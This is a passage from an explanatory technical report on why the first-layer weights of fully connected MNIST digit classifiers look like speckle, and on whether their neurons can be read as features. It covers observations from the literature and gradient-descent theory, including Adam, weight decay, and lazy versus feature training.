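# Why the first-layer weights of fully connected digit classifiers look almost random, and whether their neurons can be read as features

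## The network, its weight pictures and the expected strokes

A fully connected neural network is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, and every neuron receives a number from every neuron in the layer before. After training on pictures of handwritten digits, even a small network correctly identifies the digit in a new picture more than nine times in ten. According to a popular account, the first neurons detect short pen strokes and the later ones assemble the strokes into digits. The numbers that define a first-layer neuron can be displayed as a small image, so anyone can check for strokes by eye. These images mostly show blotches and speckle, and it is a puzzle why they look like this. A separate question is whether the neurons still stand for something a person could name, which can't be determined from the images alone.

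### The digits and the network

Digit classifiers are usually trained on MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *THE MNIST DATABASE*. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, labelled from 0 to 9, and no writer contributed to both sets. Its makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred it by its centre of mass in a 28 by 28 image. The originals were pure black and white, but rescaling left some grey along the edges of the strokes. Pixel values run from 0 for background to 255 for full ink, and networks usually receive them divided by 255, so that they range from 0 to 1. Because all the digits are about the same size and in about the same place, classifying them is far easier than reading handwriting off a page.

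The running example is a network from 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, the written version of Grant Sanderson's video lesson of the same title (2017). The network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, followed by two layers of 16 neurons each and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the largest output. Sanderson chose 16 partly because it fits on the screen.

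Each neuron has one weight for every number it receives, plus a number called a bias. The first 16 neurons have 784 × 16 + 16 = 12,560 adjustable numbers, the next 16 have 272 and the outputs have 170, which makes 13,002 in all. More than 96% of these are weights between the pixels and the first 16 neurons. This report calls those neurons the first layer because they are the first to have weights, while Sanderson counts the pixels as a layer and calls the neurons the second. Training starts with random weights and uses gradient descent, which changes all 13,002 numbers in many small steps, each of which reduces the errors on some training images. Nobody specifies which patterns the neurons should detect.

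The middle layers help the network classify digits. In the results that LeCun and colleagues list, a classifier that connects pixels straight to outputs gets 12% of the test images wrong, while a network with one middle layer of 800 neurons gets 1.6% wrong. The small 16-and-16 network gets about 4% wrong, so its weight pictures come from a network that has learned to classify digits.

### A neuron as a picture

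A first-layer neuron computes

a = ReLU(w·x + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Here x is the list of 784 pixel values, w is the neuron's list of 784 weights and b is its bias. The dot product w·x is the sum of each pixel value multiplied by its weight. Adding the bias gives the pre-activation. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Sanderson's network uses an older function, the sigmoid, which maps the pre-activation to a value between 0 and 1. A review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) calls ReLU the most popular choice and reports that networks with many layers typically learn much faster with it. The difference hardly matters for reading the weights, because neither function ever falls when the pre-activation rises.

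Each of a first-layer neuron's 784 weights belongs to one pixel, so the weights can be drawn as a 28 by 28 image, with each weight at its pixel's position. This image is the neuron's weight picture, with positive weights in blue and negative ones in red, for example. Only the first layer can be drawn this way, because a second-layer neuron has 16 weights, one per first-layer neuron, and first-layer neurons have no positions in the image.

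One can read the weight picture as a template. Geometrically, w·x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, so among images of equal length the sum is largest for the one that points most nearly the same way as w. Pixels cannot be negative, so the best possible image has ink where the weights are positive, in proportion to them, and none where they are negative. A 3 by 3 example shows the arithmetic:

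```
weights w            image x
-1  -1  -1           0   0   0.5
 2   2   2           1   1   1
-1  -1  -1           0   0   0
```

The image is a horizontal bar with a grey smudge above its right end. The middle row contributes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and the smudge contributes −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, so w·x = 5.5. With a bias of −1, the pre-activation is 4.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If all nine pixels are filled with ink, the positive and negative weights cancel, so the pre-activation is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. A vertical bar down the middle column also gives 0.

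Without the negative weights, the neuron would give the solid block the same sum as the clean bar, 6. Sanderson's hand-made edge detector has negative weights above and below the edge for the same reason. The neuron detects a horizontal bar in only one place. If the bar moves up one row, w·x drops to −3 and the neuron outputs 0, so detecting a bar anywhere else requires another neuron.

### Why people expected strokes

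Sanderson's lesson presents the expectation as a hope. People recognise digits by their parts, and a 9 is a loop above a line. Perhaps, then, each neuron in the last layer before the output responds to one such part, for instance any loop near the top of the image. A loop is made of short edges, so perhaps each first-layer neuron responds to one short edge. A 9 would switch on the edge neurons along its outline, which would switch on the neurons for "upper loop" and "long line", and those two would switch on the output for 9.

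There are decent reasons to believe something like this. Image recognition has long relied on convolutional networks, in which each neuron sees only a small patch of the image and the network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton write that the first layer of such a network typically detects edges at particular orientations and places, the second finds arrangements of edges, and the third may assemble these into parts of objects. In their later Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, they argued that deep networks work so well because each layer combines the previous layer's features in many ways into more abstract ones.

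Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, noted that first layers trained on natural images nearly always learn colour blobs and Gabor filters, which are edge detectors made of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out at the sides. When these filters don't appear, researchers suspect badly chosen settings or a bug. Yosinski and colleagues also tested how general the filters are. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, into random halves, trained a network on one half, froze its first layer and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of a network trained only on the second half. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), first-layer filters often become edge and blob detectors whatever the task.

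The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that a single cell in the brain's primary visual cortex responds most strongly to a bar of one orientation. According to *An adaptable neuromorphic model of orientation selectivity based on floating gate dynamics*, they proposed that cells at each level build their responses from cells at the level below. The cells they called simple closely resemble the toy neuron above. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* describes them as having separate excitatory and inhibitory regions and adding up their inputs roughly linearly. The two kinds of region balance under even light, just as the toy weights cancel on a solid block. The resemblance is partly by design, since simple and complex cells directly inspired the layers of convolutional networks.

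All this evidence concerns other systems. A convolutional filter is local because it has no weights outside its patch, whereas a first-layer neuron in the digit network has a weight for every pixel in the image, so nothing in the design makes it local. The regularity that Yosinski and colleagues describe also holds for natural images, which differ from small, centred digits on a blank background. Sanderson's network is also too small for a full set of small-edge detectors, however it is trained. The 20 by 20 pixel box that holds the digit divides into 16 patches of 5 by 5 pixels, so 16 neurons could cover it with one edge detector per patch, but only for a single orientation. The network's trained first-layer weights look "almost random", as 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* puts it, with only loose patterns.

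### Features, directions and neurons

A neuron that stands for something is usually said to represent a "feature", but the meaning of that word isn't settled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, combinations of neurons, the output of separate decoding tools and parts of larger circuits, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers counting any function of the input as a feature, which would include arbitrary mixtures, and also considers requiring that humans understand it, which would exclude anything people don't yet understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that the internal quantity predict when the concept is present, and that changing the quantity change what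 the network does. For digits, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input, such as a top stroke, that the network represents and uses.

One neuron or several together can represent a feature. Any weighted combination of a layer's neurons is a direction, for example 0.6 times the third neuron's output minus 0.8 times the seventh's. A single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero weight. In a distributed code, many neurons together represent each feature, and each neuron helps represent many features. The idea dates back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in the 1980s. It is attractive because a layer that can represent n yes-or-no features independently can represent 2ⁿ combinations of them. Individual neurons in such a code tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A selective, or monosemantic, neuron responds mainly to one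 feature or one group of inputs.

Any direction can carry a feature, but ReLU sets the neuron directions apart because it acts on each neuron separately. Without an activation function, one could rotate a layer's outputs in any way and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes, so no set of directions would be special. With ReLU, the rotation can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call the neurons of a layer with ReLU a privileged basis, a set of directions that the architecture treats differently from all others. They say that a privileged basis gives features some reason to line up with neurons, though features often don't. Without one, they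 say, it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable.

### Three questions

Discussions of weight pictures tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the picture is recognisable, which depends on the weights and the human viewer. The second is whether the neuron responds selectively, which depends on both the weights and the images, since the same neuron can be selective on one set of images and indiscriminate on another. The third is whether the neuron is the right unit of explanation, or whether some other direction or the whole layer would better describe what the network does.

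The answers can come apart even in nine pixels. Suppose the only images are a bar of ink along the top row, a bar along the bottom row, and both bars at once. The three pixels of a bar always appear together, so a neuron with zero bias responds only to two totals, the sum of its top-row weights and the sum of its bottom-row weights. How a total splits across the three pixels makes no difference. Nor do the middle-row weights, which always multiply zero. Here are two neurons for this small world:

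```
speckled neuron      column neuron
 5  -4   2           0   1   0
 7  -6   3           0   1   0
-3   1   2           0   1   0
```

Add two more, P and Q, whose top-row and bottom-row totals are 2 and 1 for P, and 1 and 2 for Q. The responses are:

| | Top bar | Bottom bar | Both bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckled neuron | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Column neuron | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron P | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Neuron Q | 1 | 2 | 3 |
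| Direction (2P − Q)/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The speckled neuron detects the top bar perfectly, even though its picture looks like noise. The column neuron's picture is a clear vertical stroke, but that shape never occurs in this example, and the neuron does not distinguish a top bar from a bottom one. Judging the neurons by their pictures would give the wrong answer for both. The pixels of a stroke in a real digit vary together only loosely, so the example proves nothing about a trained network. It does show that a neuron can detect a feature even when its picture looks like noise.

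P and Q each respond to both bars, so studying them one at a time would not reveal a clean detector for either bar. But (2P − Q)/3 is 1 exactly when the top bar is present, and (2Q − P)/3 is 1 exactly when the bottom bar is present. The layer therefore represents both features, in directions that don't line up with single neurons. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that studying single neurons will reveal little if a network stores its information in such directions. According to the short history in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), interpretability research has moved from single units to directions, and then to the activity of whole populations. We can measure how closely digit networks resemble P and Q by testing their neurons against other directions in the same layer.

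Selectivity also doesn't show whether neurons are the right units for explaining the network. If the speckled neuron's outgoing weights were all zero, it would still detect the top bar perfectly, but it wouldn't help explain the network's answers because nothing it computes would reach the next layer.

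## What trained first-layer weights look like

In the online version of the 3Blue1Brown lesson, readers can draw a digit and click on any first-layer neuron to see a picture of its weights. The pictures show what 3Blue1Brown calls "strange blobby shapes" rather than the hoped-for short edges.

The lesson's explanation is that training found a local minimum, a setting of the 13,002 weights and biases at which any small change increases the training error, even though a better setting may exist elsewhere. On this account, the network settled on numbers that classify most images without capturing patterns as general as strokes. The lesson doesn't test this hypothesis. For it to be right, a stroke-based solution that does better on the training images should exist, and gradient descent must have missed it. A linear classifier offers one test, because its training has no poor local minimum to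 get stuck in. Training may not even end at a minimum. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) refers to "apparent" local minima, because a network that has stopped improving may still have a narrow path to a better setting that gradient descent cannot find.

### Other networks trained on labels

*Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a similar demonstration in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a network with one hidden layer of 40 neurons and draws the first-layer weights of 16 of them as images. Training lasts only eight passes over 21,000 images, and the whole script runs in about six seconds. The trained network correctly classifies 98.6% of its training images and 95.3% of the remaining images. Its training error still fell by 15% in the last pass, so it had not reached a minimum. According to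 the documentation, longer training would make the weights look much smoother.

Long training doesn't always remove the speckle, though. In *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, Krotov and Hopfield (2018) trained a network with 2,000 first-layer neurons until it made no errors on the training images and about 1.5% on the test images. They drew the weights of 20 randomly chosen neurons. Almost all the pictures had full-strength weights at the edges, where the pixels are nearly always blank, except at pixels that are blank in all 60,000 training images, whose weights gradient descent doesn't change. If all the weights started out at similar sizes, training must have enlarged those at the rarely inked pixels, so the edge speckle in this network isn't just left over from the initial weights.

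Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, plotted the weights of 100 random first-layer neurons from a network with two layers of 500 neurons. They found the weights "difficult to interpret" after ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced pictures that looked more like strokes.

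Erhan and colleagues are less pessimistic. They trained networks with up to 1,200 neurons per layer on an endless supply of randomly distorted MNIST digits, and wrote that the first-layer weights "do seem to correspond to localized features". Ordinary MNIST gave similar pictures, so the distortions don't explain the difference. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since few people would call a compact blob a stroke, even though it is local. Erhan and colleagues were also comparing the first layer with second and third layers that they found harder to interpret. The networks also had different training settings. Both papers rely on visual inspection, with no measure of how local a picture must be to count as a localized feature.

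These networks, which have from 16 to 2,000 first-layer neurons, share only a few traits. The centre of a typical picture has some structure, usually loose blobs of positive and negative weight. Speckle often fills the edges, and only a few pictures contain a recognisable stroke. Nearly half of each picture, 384 of its 784 pixels, lies outside the central 20 by 20 square, in a margin that digits seldom reach.

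### Are unstructured weights unused?

The scikit-learn page suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if weights look unstructured, the network may not have used some of them. This is partly right for individual weights. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) took a network with 300 first-layer neurons, removed all weights below a threshold and retrained the rest. Only 8% of the first-layer weights remained, or about 63 per neuron, yet the test error fell from 1.64% to 1.59%. The remaining weights lay mostly in the centre of the image. *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which removed whole groups of weights from a similar network, also concluded that pixels near the border carry little information about the digit.

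But small weights can together contribute to a network's accuracy even if the network can be retrained to do without them. Han and colleagues found that accuracy drops considerably if one removes the small weights without retraining the network.

The rule of thumb is much weaker for whole neurons. In *Unsupervised End-to-End Training with a Self-Defined Target*, Liu, Laydevant and colleagues (2024) left the weights of some networks at their random initial values and trained only a linear classifier on the outputs. With all the MNIST labels available, these networks matched the accuracy of networks with trained weights, about 97%, even though the weight pictures of an untrained layer are pure noise.

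The scikit-learn example is inconclusive. Its network has only 40 neurons and had very little training, and the example includes no test of whether removing a neuron whose weights look noisy would change any of the network's answers.

### Networks that learn without labels

Pictures of the weights tend to be clearer when a network learns to model the images themselves, without labels. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) reports that first-layer weights trained this way on digits often look like stroke detectors. A University of Toronto lecture slide, *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, shows the weights of 100 neurons that learned to reconstruct images of the digit 2. Most of the features are local even though every neuron has a weight for every pixel, so full connection to the image doesn't prevent local patterns from forming.

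Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, examined a larger network of this kind, called a deep belief network. It has 784 inputs followed by layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons. Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which adjusts its weights until the patterns it generates have the same statistics as those it receives. The researchers trained the layers one at a time, with 50 passes for each.

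The first layer developed small, localised patterns such as spots and short strokes. Many neurons had one compact region that excited them and negative weights almost everywhere else. Testolin and colleagues suggest that the high contrast between the digits and their uniform background encourages this shift towards negative weights, since a network they trained on natural images didn't show it. Some neurons had no localised feature, and their pictures were a "fuzzy blurred blob". Testolin and colleagues drew third-layer neurons by adding up the pictures of earlier ones. Many third-layer neurons were dead, meaning that they had no useful function, and all of these had exactly the same picture, so a useless neuron need not look random.

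Krotov and Hopfield made the most direct comparison. Besides their ordinary network, they trained the first layer of another network of the same size without labels. For each image, the training rule moved the weights of the neuron that responded most strongly towards the image, and those of a close runner-up away from it. They then froze this layer and trained the output layer with labels. The weight pictures included a slanted line, a corner and larger shapes, and the weights at the edges of the pictures were zero. The test error was 1.52%, practically the same as for the ordinary network, whose weights looked speckled.

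This is evidence against the local-minimum explanation. A network with cleaner, partly stroke-like pictures exists, but it is no more accurate on new digits and slightly less accurate on the training images, with 0.41% errors compared with none. So gradient descent did not overlook a better solution of this kind, at least in networks with 2,000 first-layer neurons. A network with only 16 might be different.

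### The noise test

The 3Blue1Brown lesson also shows the network confidently classifying an image of random noise as a 5, where one might expect ten weak or equal outputs. The lesson interprets this as a sign that the network can recognise digits but cannot draw them. It attributes much of this to the training, which used only clear, centred digits and did not reward uncertain outputs.

Digit classifiers often assign high probability to a digit when the input is noise. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a fully connected network, 256 neurons wide, that got only 1.69% of test digits wrong. On Gaussian noise, where each pixel is drawn at random from a bell curve, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. On noise with all pixel values equally likely, the average was 83%. In *Explaining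 and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested another digit network on 10,000 Gaussian noise images, and it gave some digit a probability above one half in 98% of cases. It classified 45% of those images as a 5 and none as an 8.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the nearly linear response of such networks. Doubling an image's pixel values doubles w·x. In a ReLU network without biases, it also doubles all the later sums and the gaps between the outputs. Softmax, the usual final step, turns these gaps into probabilities, and large gaps become near-certainty. Goodfellow's noise images are far from any digit. Treated as vectors of pixel values, they have a length of about 28, roughly three times that of a typical digit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training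 data* that ReLU networks almost always become highly confident far from their training images. The argument doesn't carry over exactly to Sanderson's network, because its sigmoids level off for large inputs.

None of this depends on what the weight pictures look like. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same fault in a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, which confidently labelled 93% of noise images. They could also change the behaviour in other ways:

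- With separate yes-or-no outputs in place of softmax, the digit network's error rate on noise fell from 98% to 68%.
- After training with noise images included, a network of the same type made no errors on Gaussian noise, and it classified real digits as well as before.

*Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (2020) reports a similar effect from an output layer that bases its confidence on the distance to a typical example of each class. Ordinary networks generally classified noise with confidence above 0.9, while networks with this output layer did so with nearly zero confidence. The noise test therefore shows that the 3Blue1Brown network is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, which matters for any use outside MNIST. The test is poor evidence about whether the first-layer neurons detect strokes, because a network of perfect stroke detectors could fail in the same way.

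### What looking cannot settle

How a weight picture looks depends partly on how weights are mapped to shades of grey. The scikit-learn example uses one grey scale for all its neurons, so a neuron with small weights looks flat even if they form a clear pattern. It also draws every weight beyond half of the most extreme value as fully black or white, which hides differences among the largest weights. Testolin and colleagues instead scale each picture separately, with its smallest weight black and its largest white. This makes faint patterns visible, but it also gives tiny random weights as much contrast as large ones. Zero can also have a different shade in each picture. If a neuron's weights run from −0.6 to 0.2, a weight of zero appears three quarters of the way from black to white, and a viewer could easily mistake it for a positive weight.

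A small sample of neurons can show what is typical of a layer, but it can't rule out a useful minority. The lesson's network has just 16 neurons in its first layer, so one can look at them all, but Krotov and Hopfield showed 20 of 2,000. If 5% of a layer's neurons were clean stroke detectors, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

A neuron can easily pick up structure that is too faint for the eye to find in a noisy picture of its weights. For example, a stroke might cover 100 pixels where the neuron's weights are random but shifted upwards by 0.3 standard deviations. No single weight stands out, and the picture looks like speckle. When the stroke appears, the neuron adds these weights together. The shifts add up to 30 standard deviations, while the random parts typically add up to only about 10 in either direction, because many of them cancel. The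 neuron therefore responds to the stroke quite reliably.

*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) shows that pictures that look less like digits can be better at classifying them. Borji and Lin gave a million noise images to a trained digit classifier and averaged the images it assigned to each digit, producing ten pictures. For a convolutional network, the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. The averages for a fully connected network and for logistic regression, a linear classifier without middle layers, didn't resemble digits. Borji and Lin then used each set of ten pictures as templates, assigning every test digit to the template with the largest dot product. The convolutional network's templates got 25.8% right, while those from logistic regression got 47.6%. These templates are averages of inputs rather than pictures of weights.

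*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), a study of networks that learn by trial and error, also found pictures of fully connected weights difficult to reason about and used statistical measures instead.

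## Theory: how gradient descent leaves noise in the weights

A first-layer neuron's weights are its random initial values plus a blend of training images that gradient descent added. Plain gradient descent does nothing to remove the initial values, so the weights can still look speckled when plotted as an image, even in a network that has learned a great deal.

### What one training step does

Take one training image x and one first-layer neuron. The neuron's error signal, δ, is the rate at which the network's error on this image falls as the neuron's pre-activation rises. Raising one pixel's weight a little raises the pre-activation by that amount times the ink at the pixel. Gradient descent therefore changes each weight in proportion to δ times the pixel's value, and the whole weight picture becomes

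w + η δ x,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the steps. If δ is positive, the step adds a faint copy of the digit to the weight picture. If δ is negative, it subtracts one. In practice each step averages over a small batch of images, often 64, so it adds and subtracts many faint digits at once.

Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, work out the error signal for a network with one middle layer and a softmax output. If the neuron is off for the image, δ is zero. If it is on, then

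δ = sum over the nine wrong digits i of pᵢ (a − aᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong digit i, aᵢ is the neuron's outgoing weight to that digit's output, and a is its outgoing weight to the correct one. Suppose a neuron has an outgoing weight of 0.5 to the output for 7 and −0.5 to the output for 1. The network sees a 7 and gives it a probability of 0.6, with the other 0.4 on 1. Then δ = 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4, and the step adds this 7 to the weight picture. If the network sees a 1 and puts 0.4 on 7, then δ = −0.4, and the step subtracts the 1. Over many steps the picture collects sevens minus ones. Once the network is nearly certain of the right answer for an image, the pᵢ are close to zero and the image stops contributing, so late in training the awkward images do most of the work.

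In a network with more layers the formula for δ is longer, but the step is still δ times the image, because the pixels enter the network only through w·x. Adding up all the steps gives

final weights = initial weights + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … ,

with one coefficient for each training image, positive or negative.

This formula makes strokes look unlikely. It combines whole digits, written with different slants and widths, and no step cuts a digit into parts. A clean stroke can appear only if the coefficients happen to cancel everything else, which a blurred mixture of light and dark regions doesn't require.

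The formula also shows which noise survives. For any pattern u of pixel values, the amount of u in the learned change is the sum of the amounts in the training images, each weighted by its coefficient. Digits contain little fine speckle. Their neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values, so when one multiplies a digit by a random pattern of pluses and minuses and adds up the result, most of it cancels. Training therefore adds little speckle to the weights and removes little of what is already there.

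### Pixels with little or no ink

The extreme case is a pixel that is blank in every training image. Its value x is always 0, so every step changes its weight by exactly 0, and the weight keeps its random initial value. Cook (2018), in *Warning message while training the Model*, a reply on a software forum, explains that some pixels, such as those in the four corners, are zero in all 42,000 images of one widely used training file. For the full set of 60,000 images, people often give the number of always-blank pixels as 67 out of 784. The margin contains 384 pixels, so most of them have ink in at least one image.

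Many training scripts normalise the images by subtracting the average pixel value of the whole data set, about 0.13, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.31. A blank pixel then has the value −0.42 instead of 0, so its weight changes during training. But the always-blank pixels have this same value in every image, so their weights all shift by the same amount. The corner speckle keeps its pattern and becomes a little lighter or darker overall.

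Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, treats rarely inked pixels very differently from plain gradient descent. For every weight, it keeps a running average m of the recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it moves the weight by about η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Halving the ink at a pixel halves both m and √v, so the weight for a faint grey pixel moves as far as it would if the pixel were fully inked.

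Rare ink moves weights even further. Suppose an edge pixel has been blank for thousands of steps, and then an image with ink there produces a gradient g. Adam's usual settings add a tenth of g to m and a thousandth of g² to v, so the weight's first step is 0.1 ÷ √0.001 ≈ 3.2 times η. After that, m shrinks by a tenth per step while v barely changes, so the weight moves about 32η in total. At the usual η of 0.001, that single image moves the weight by about 0.03, more than the typical size of an initial weight. Plain gradient descent with η = 0.1, a batch of 64, δ = 0.4 and half-strength ink would have moved it by 0.0003.

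Central pixels get no such boost because they receive a gradient in nearly every step, and these gradients partly cancel in m while their squares accumulate in v. The boost also requires inputs that run from 0 to 1, since normalisation makes blank pixels nonzero and so prevents v from becoming small.

This effect of Adam could produce edge speckle like that in Krotov and Hopfield's pictures. The speckle could also come from fitting unusual digits, because their network fitted every training image and a stray bit of ink near the edge can help distinguish an oddly written digit.

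### Weight decay

Weight decay is the usual way to remove the initial noise from a network's weights. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is a small constant, in addition to applying the change from the images. After T steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of the initial noise is left. The learned part shrinks too, but new images replenish only that part.

How much noise this removes depends heavily on λ. Ten passes through the 60,000 training images in batches of 64 take 9,380 steps. With η = 0.1:

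| λ | Factor per step | Initial noise left after 9,380 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.99999 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 39% |

Even at λ = 0.001, bringing the noise down to 1% would take about 49 passes. So a network can use weight decay, in the sense that the setting is switched on, and still show nearly all its initial speckle. The always-blank pixels offer an easy check. With inputs from 0 to 1 their weights receive nothing from the images, so at the end of training they should equal their initial values times the factor in the last column. (Under Adam the arithmetic holds only for the version that applies the decay separately from the division by √v.)

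Theoretical papers sometimes assume much stronger decay. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) define λ so that each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 2ηλ, and in their proof they set this factor to zero for the first step. That erases the initial weights and leaves only the blend of images. With η = 0.1, this requires λ = 5, thousands of times larger than in the table.

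### Signal and noise in one neuron

A constructed example shows how a neuron can respond to digits even if its weights are mostly noise. By default, the software library PyTorch draws the initial weights of a neuron with 784 inputs uniformly from the range −1/28 to 1/28. Their typical size is 1/28 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.021, and the vector of all 784 weights has a length of about 0.58. Suppose training adds a change of length 0.5. Because this change is a blend of digits, suppose also that it lies entirely within the 50 directions in pixel space in which digits vary most. The noise is spread evenly over all 784 directions.

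| | Initial noise | Learned change |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Typical size per pixel | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Length within the 50 digit directions | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Length within the other 734 directions | 0.56 | 0 |

The second row shows why the picture looks random or nearly so: at a typical pixel, the noise is slightly larger than the learned change. The neuron's response to digits depends on the 50 directions in the third row, because differences between digits lie in those directions, and there the learned change is 3.4 times as large as the noise. The other 734 directions hold almost all of the speckle, which has almost no effect on how the neuron distinguishes digits.

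The example also fits the most common layout in real weight pictures, which has loose blobs in the middle and speckle at the edges. If the learned change falls entirely on the 400 central pixels, its typical size is 0.5 ÷ √400 = 0.025 there, a little above the noise, and zero in the margin.

The length of 0.5 and the 50 directions are assumptions, and the result depends on both. If the change were spread over 200 directions, it would be 1.7 times as large as the noise in those directions. If its length were 0.1, the noise would be larger than the change even within the 50 directions, and the neuron would respond to digits much as it did before training. Larger initial weights have the same effect as a smaller change. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) increased the initial first-layer weights of two-layer networks trained on small colour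 photographs and photographed house numbers. The weights then moved less relative to their size. The networks still fitted the training images perfectly, but their accuracy on new images dropped. With the sine, an unusual activation function, it dropped to chance.

### Signal and noise across neurons

Even noise that affects a neuron's response can cancel when the next layer adds up many neurons. Suppose the random parts of 1,000 neurons each push a certain output up or down by 1, regardless of the right answer. Most of these pushes cancel, and the total is typically about √1,000 ≈ 32 in one direction or the other. If training adds a push of only 0.1 per neuron, always in the right direction, those pushes add up to 100, which outweighs the noise. Li and Liang use this to explain why the learned part of the weights can be much smaller than the random part while the network remains accurate.

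The random pushes cancel well enough only in a wide layer. With 16 neurons, they typically add up to 4 and the learned ones to only 1.6, so a network like Sanderson's has to change each neuron much more than a very wide network does.

Li and Liang prove a version of this idea. They assume that the images of each class form a few tight clusters, well separated from those of other classes, and they train only the first layer. If the network is wide enough, gradient descent reaches a low error on new data while the weights stay close to their initial values. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given image. In a wide network, each neuron's weights move so little that few of these on-off states change, so training behaves much like training a linear model.

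They also tested this on artificial data with 20 clusters. Fewer than a tenth of the neurons' on-off states changed during training, and the learned change was less than a tenth as long as the initial weights. This change was concentrated in about 20 patterns, matching the number of clusters, but the final weights showed no such structure. On MNIST they saw the same tendencies, which were weaker but grew stronger with width. Real digits don't form tight, separate clusters, and the theorem can require very wide networks, so this is only a possible mechanism for small digit networks.

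### Lazy training and feature training

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this kind of learning "lazy training". A network trains lazily if it behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the initial weights. Its outputs change a lot, while its weights and the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights barely change.

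Chizat and colleagues argue that lazy training is caused by the scale of the output rather than by width, and that multiplying the output of almost any model by a large number α can produce it. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs α(w² − 1). It starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and trains until the output is 1. With α = 1, the weight has to rise to 1.41, and the slope of w² rises with it from 2 to 2.83. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the slope stays at about 2. In general, the weights need to move by an amount proportional to 1/α, so a larger α leaves them closer to where they started.

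Large initial weights have much the same effect as a large α. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by four if it has two layers and by eight if it has three. Width also matters because, with the usual sizes of initial weights, a wider network has more neurons that can each contribute a small part of the change.

The opposite of lazy training is feature training (many papers call it "rich"), in which the weights move far enough that the slopes change too. Researchers often distinguish the two with the neural tangent kernel, which is the dot product of the network's gradients on two images. It measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for the other. The kernel stays fixed at the value set by the random initial weights in lazy training, but adapts to the data in feature training. According to the review *There Will Be a Scientific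 Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), researchers still dispute what feature learning is, but they agree that it at least requires the activity of the middle layers to change from its initial values.

The weight pictures of a purely lazy network would be indistinguishable from its initial noise. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compares lazy and feature-trained networks on a small artificial task with some irrelevant inputs. The feature-trained networks learned input weights that filtered out the irrelevant inputs, while the lazy networks mixed every input at random into the next layer. Chizat and colleagues found a similar contrast with data generated by a network of three neurons. Trained neurons that started with small weights lined up with those three, while neurons that started with large weights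 hardly moved, although they fitted the training data just as well.

### Does lazy training cost accuracy on digits?

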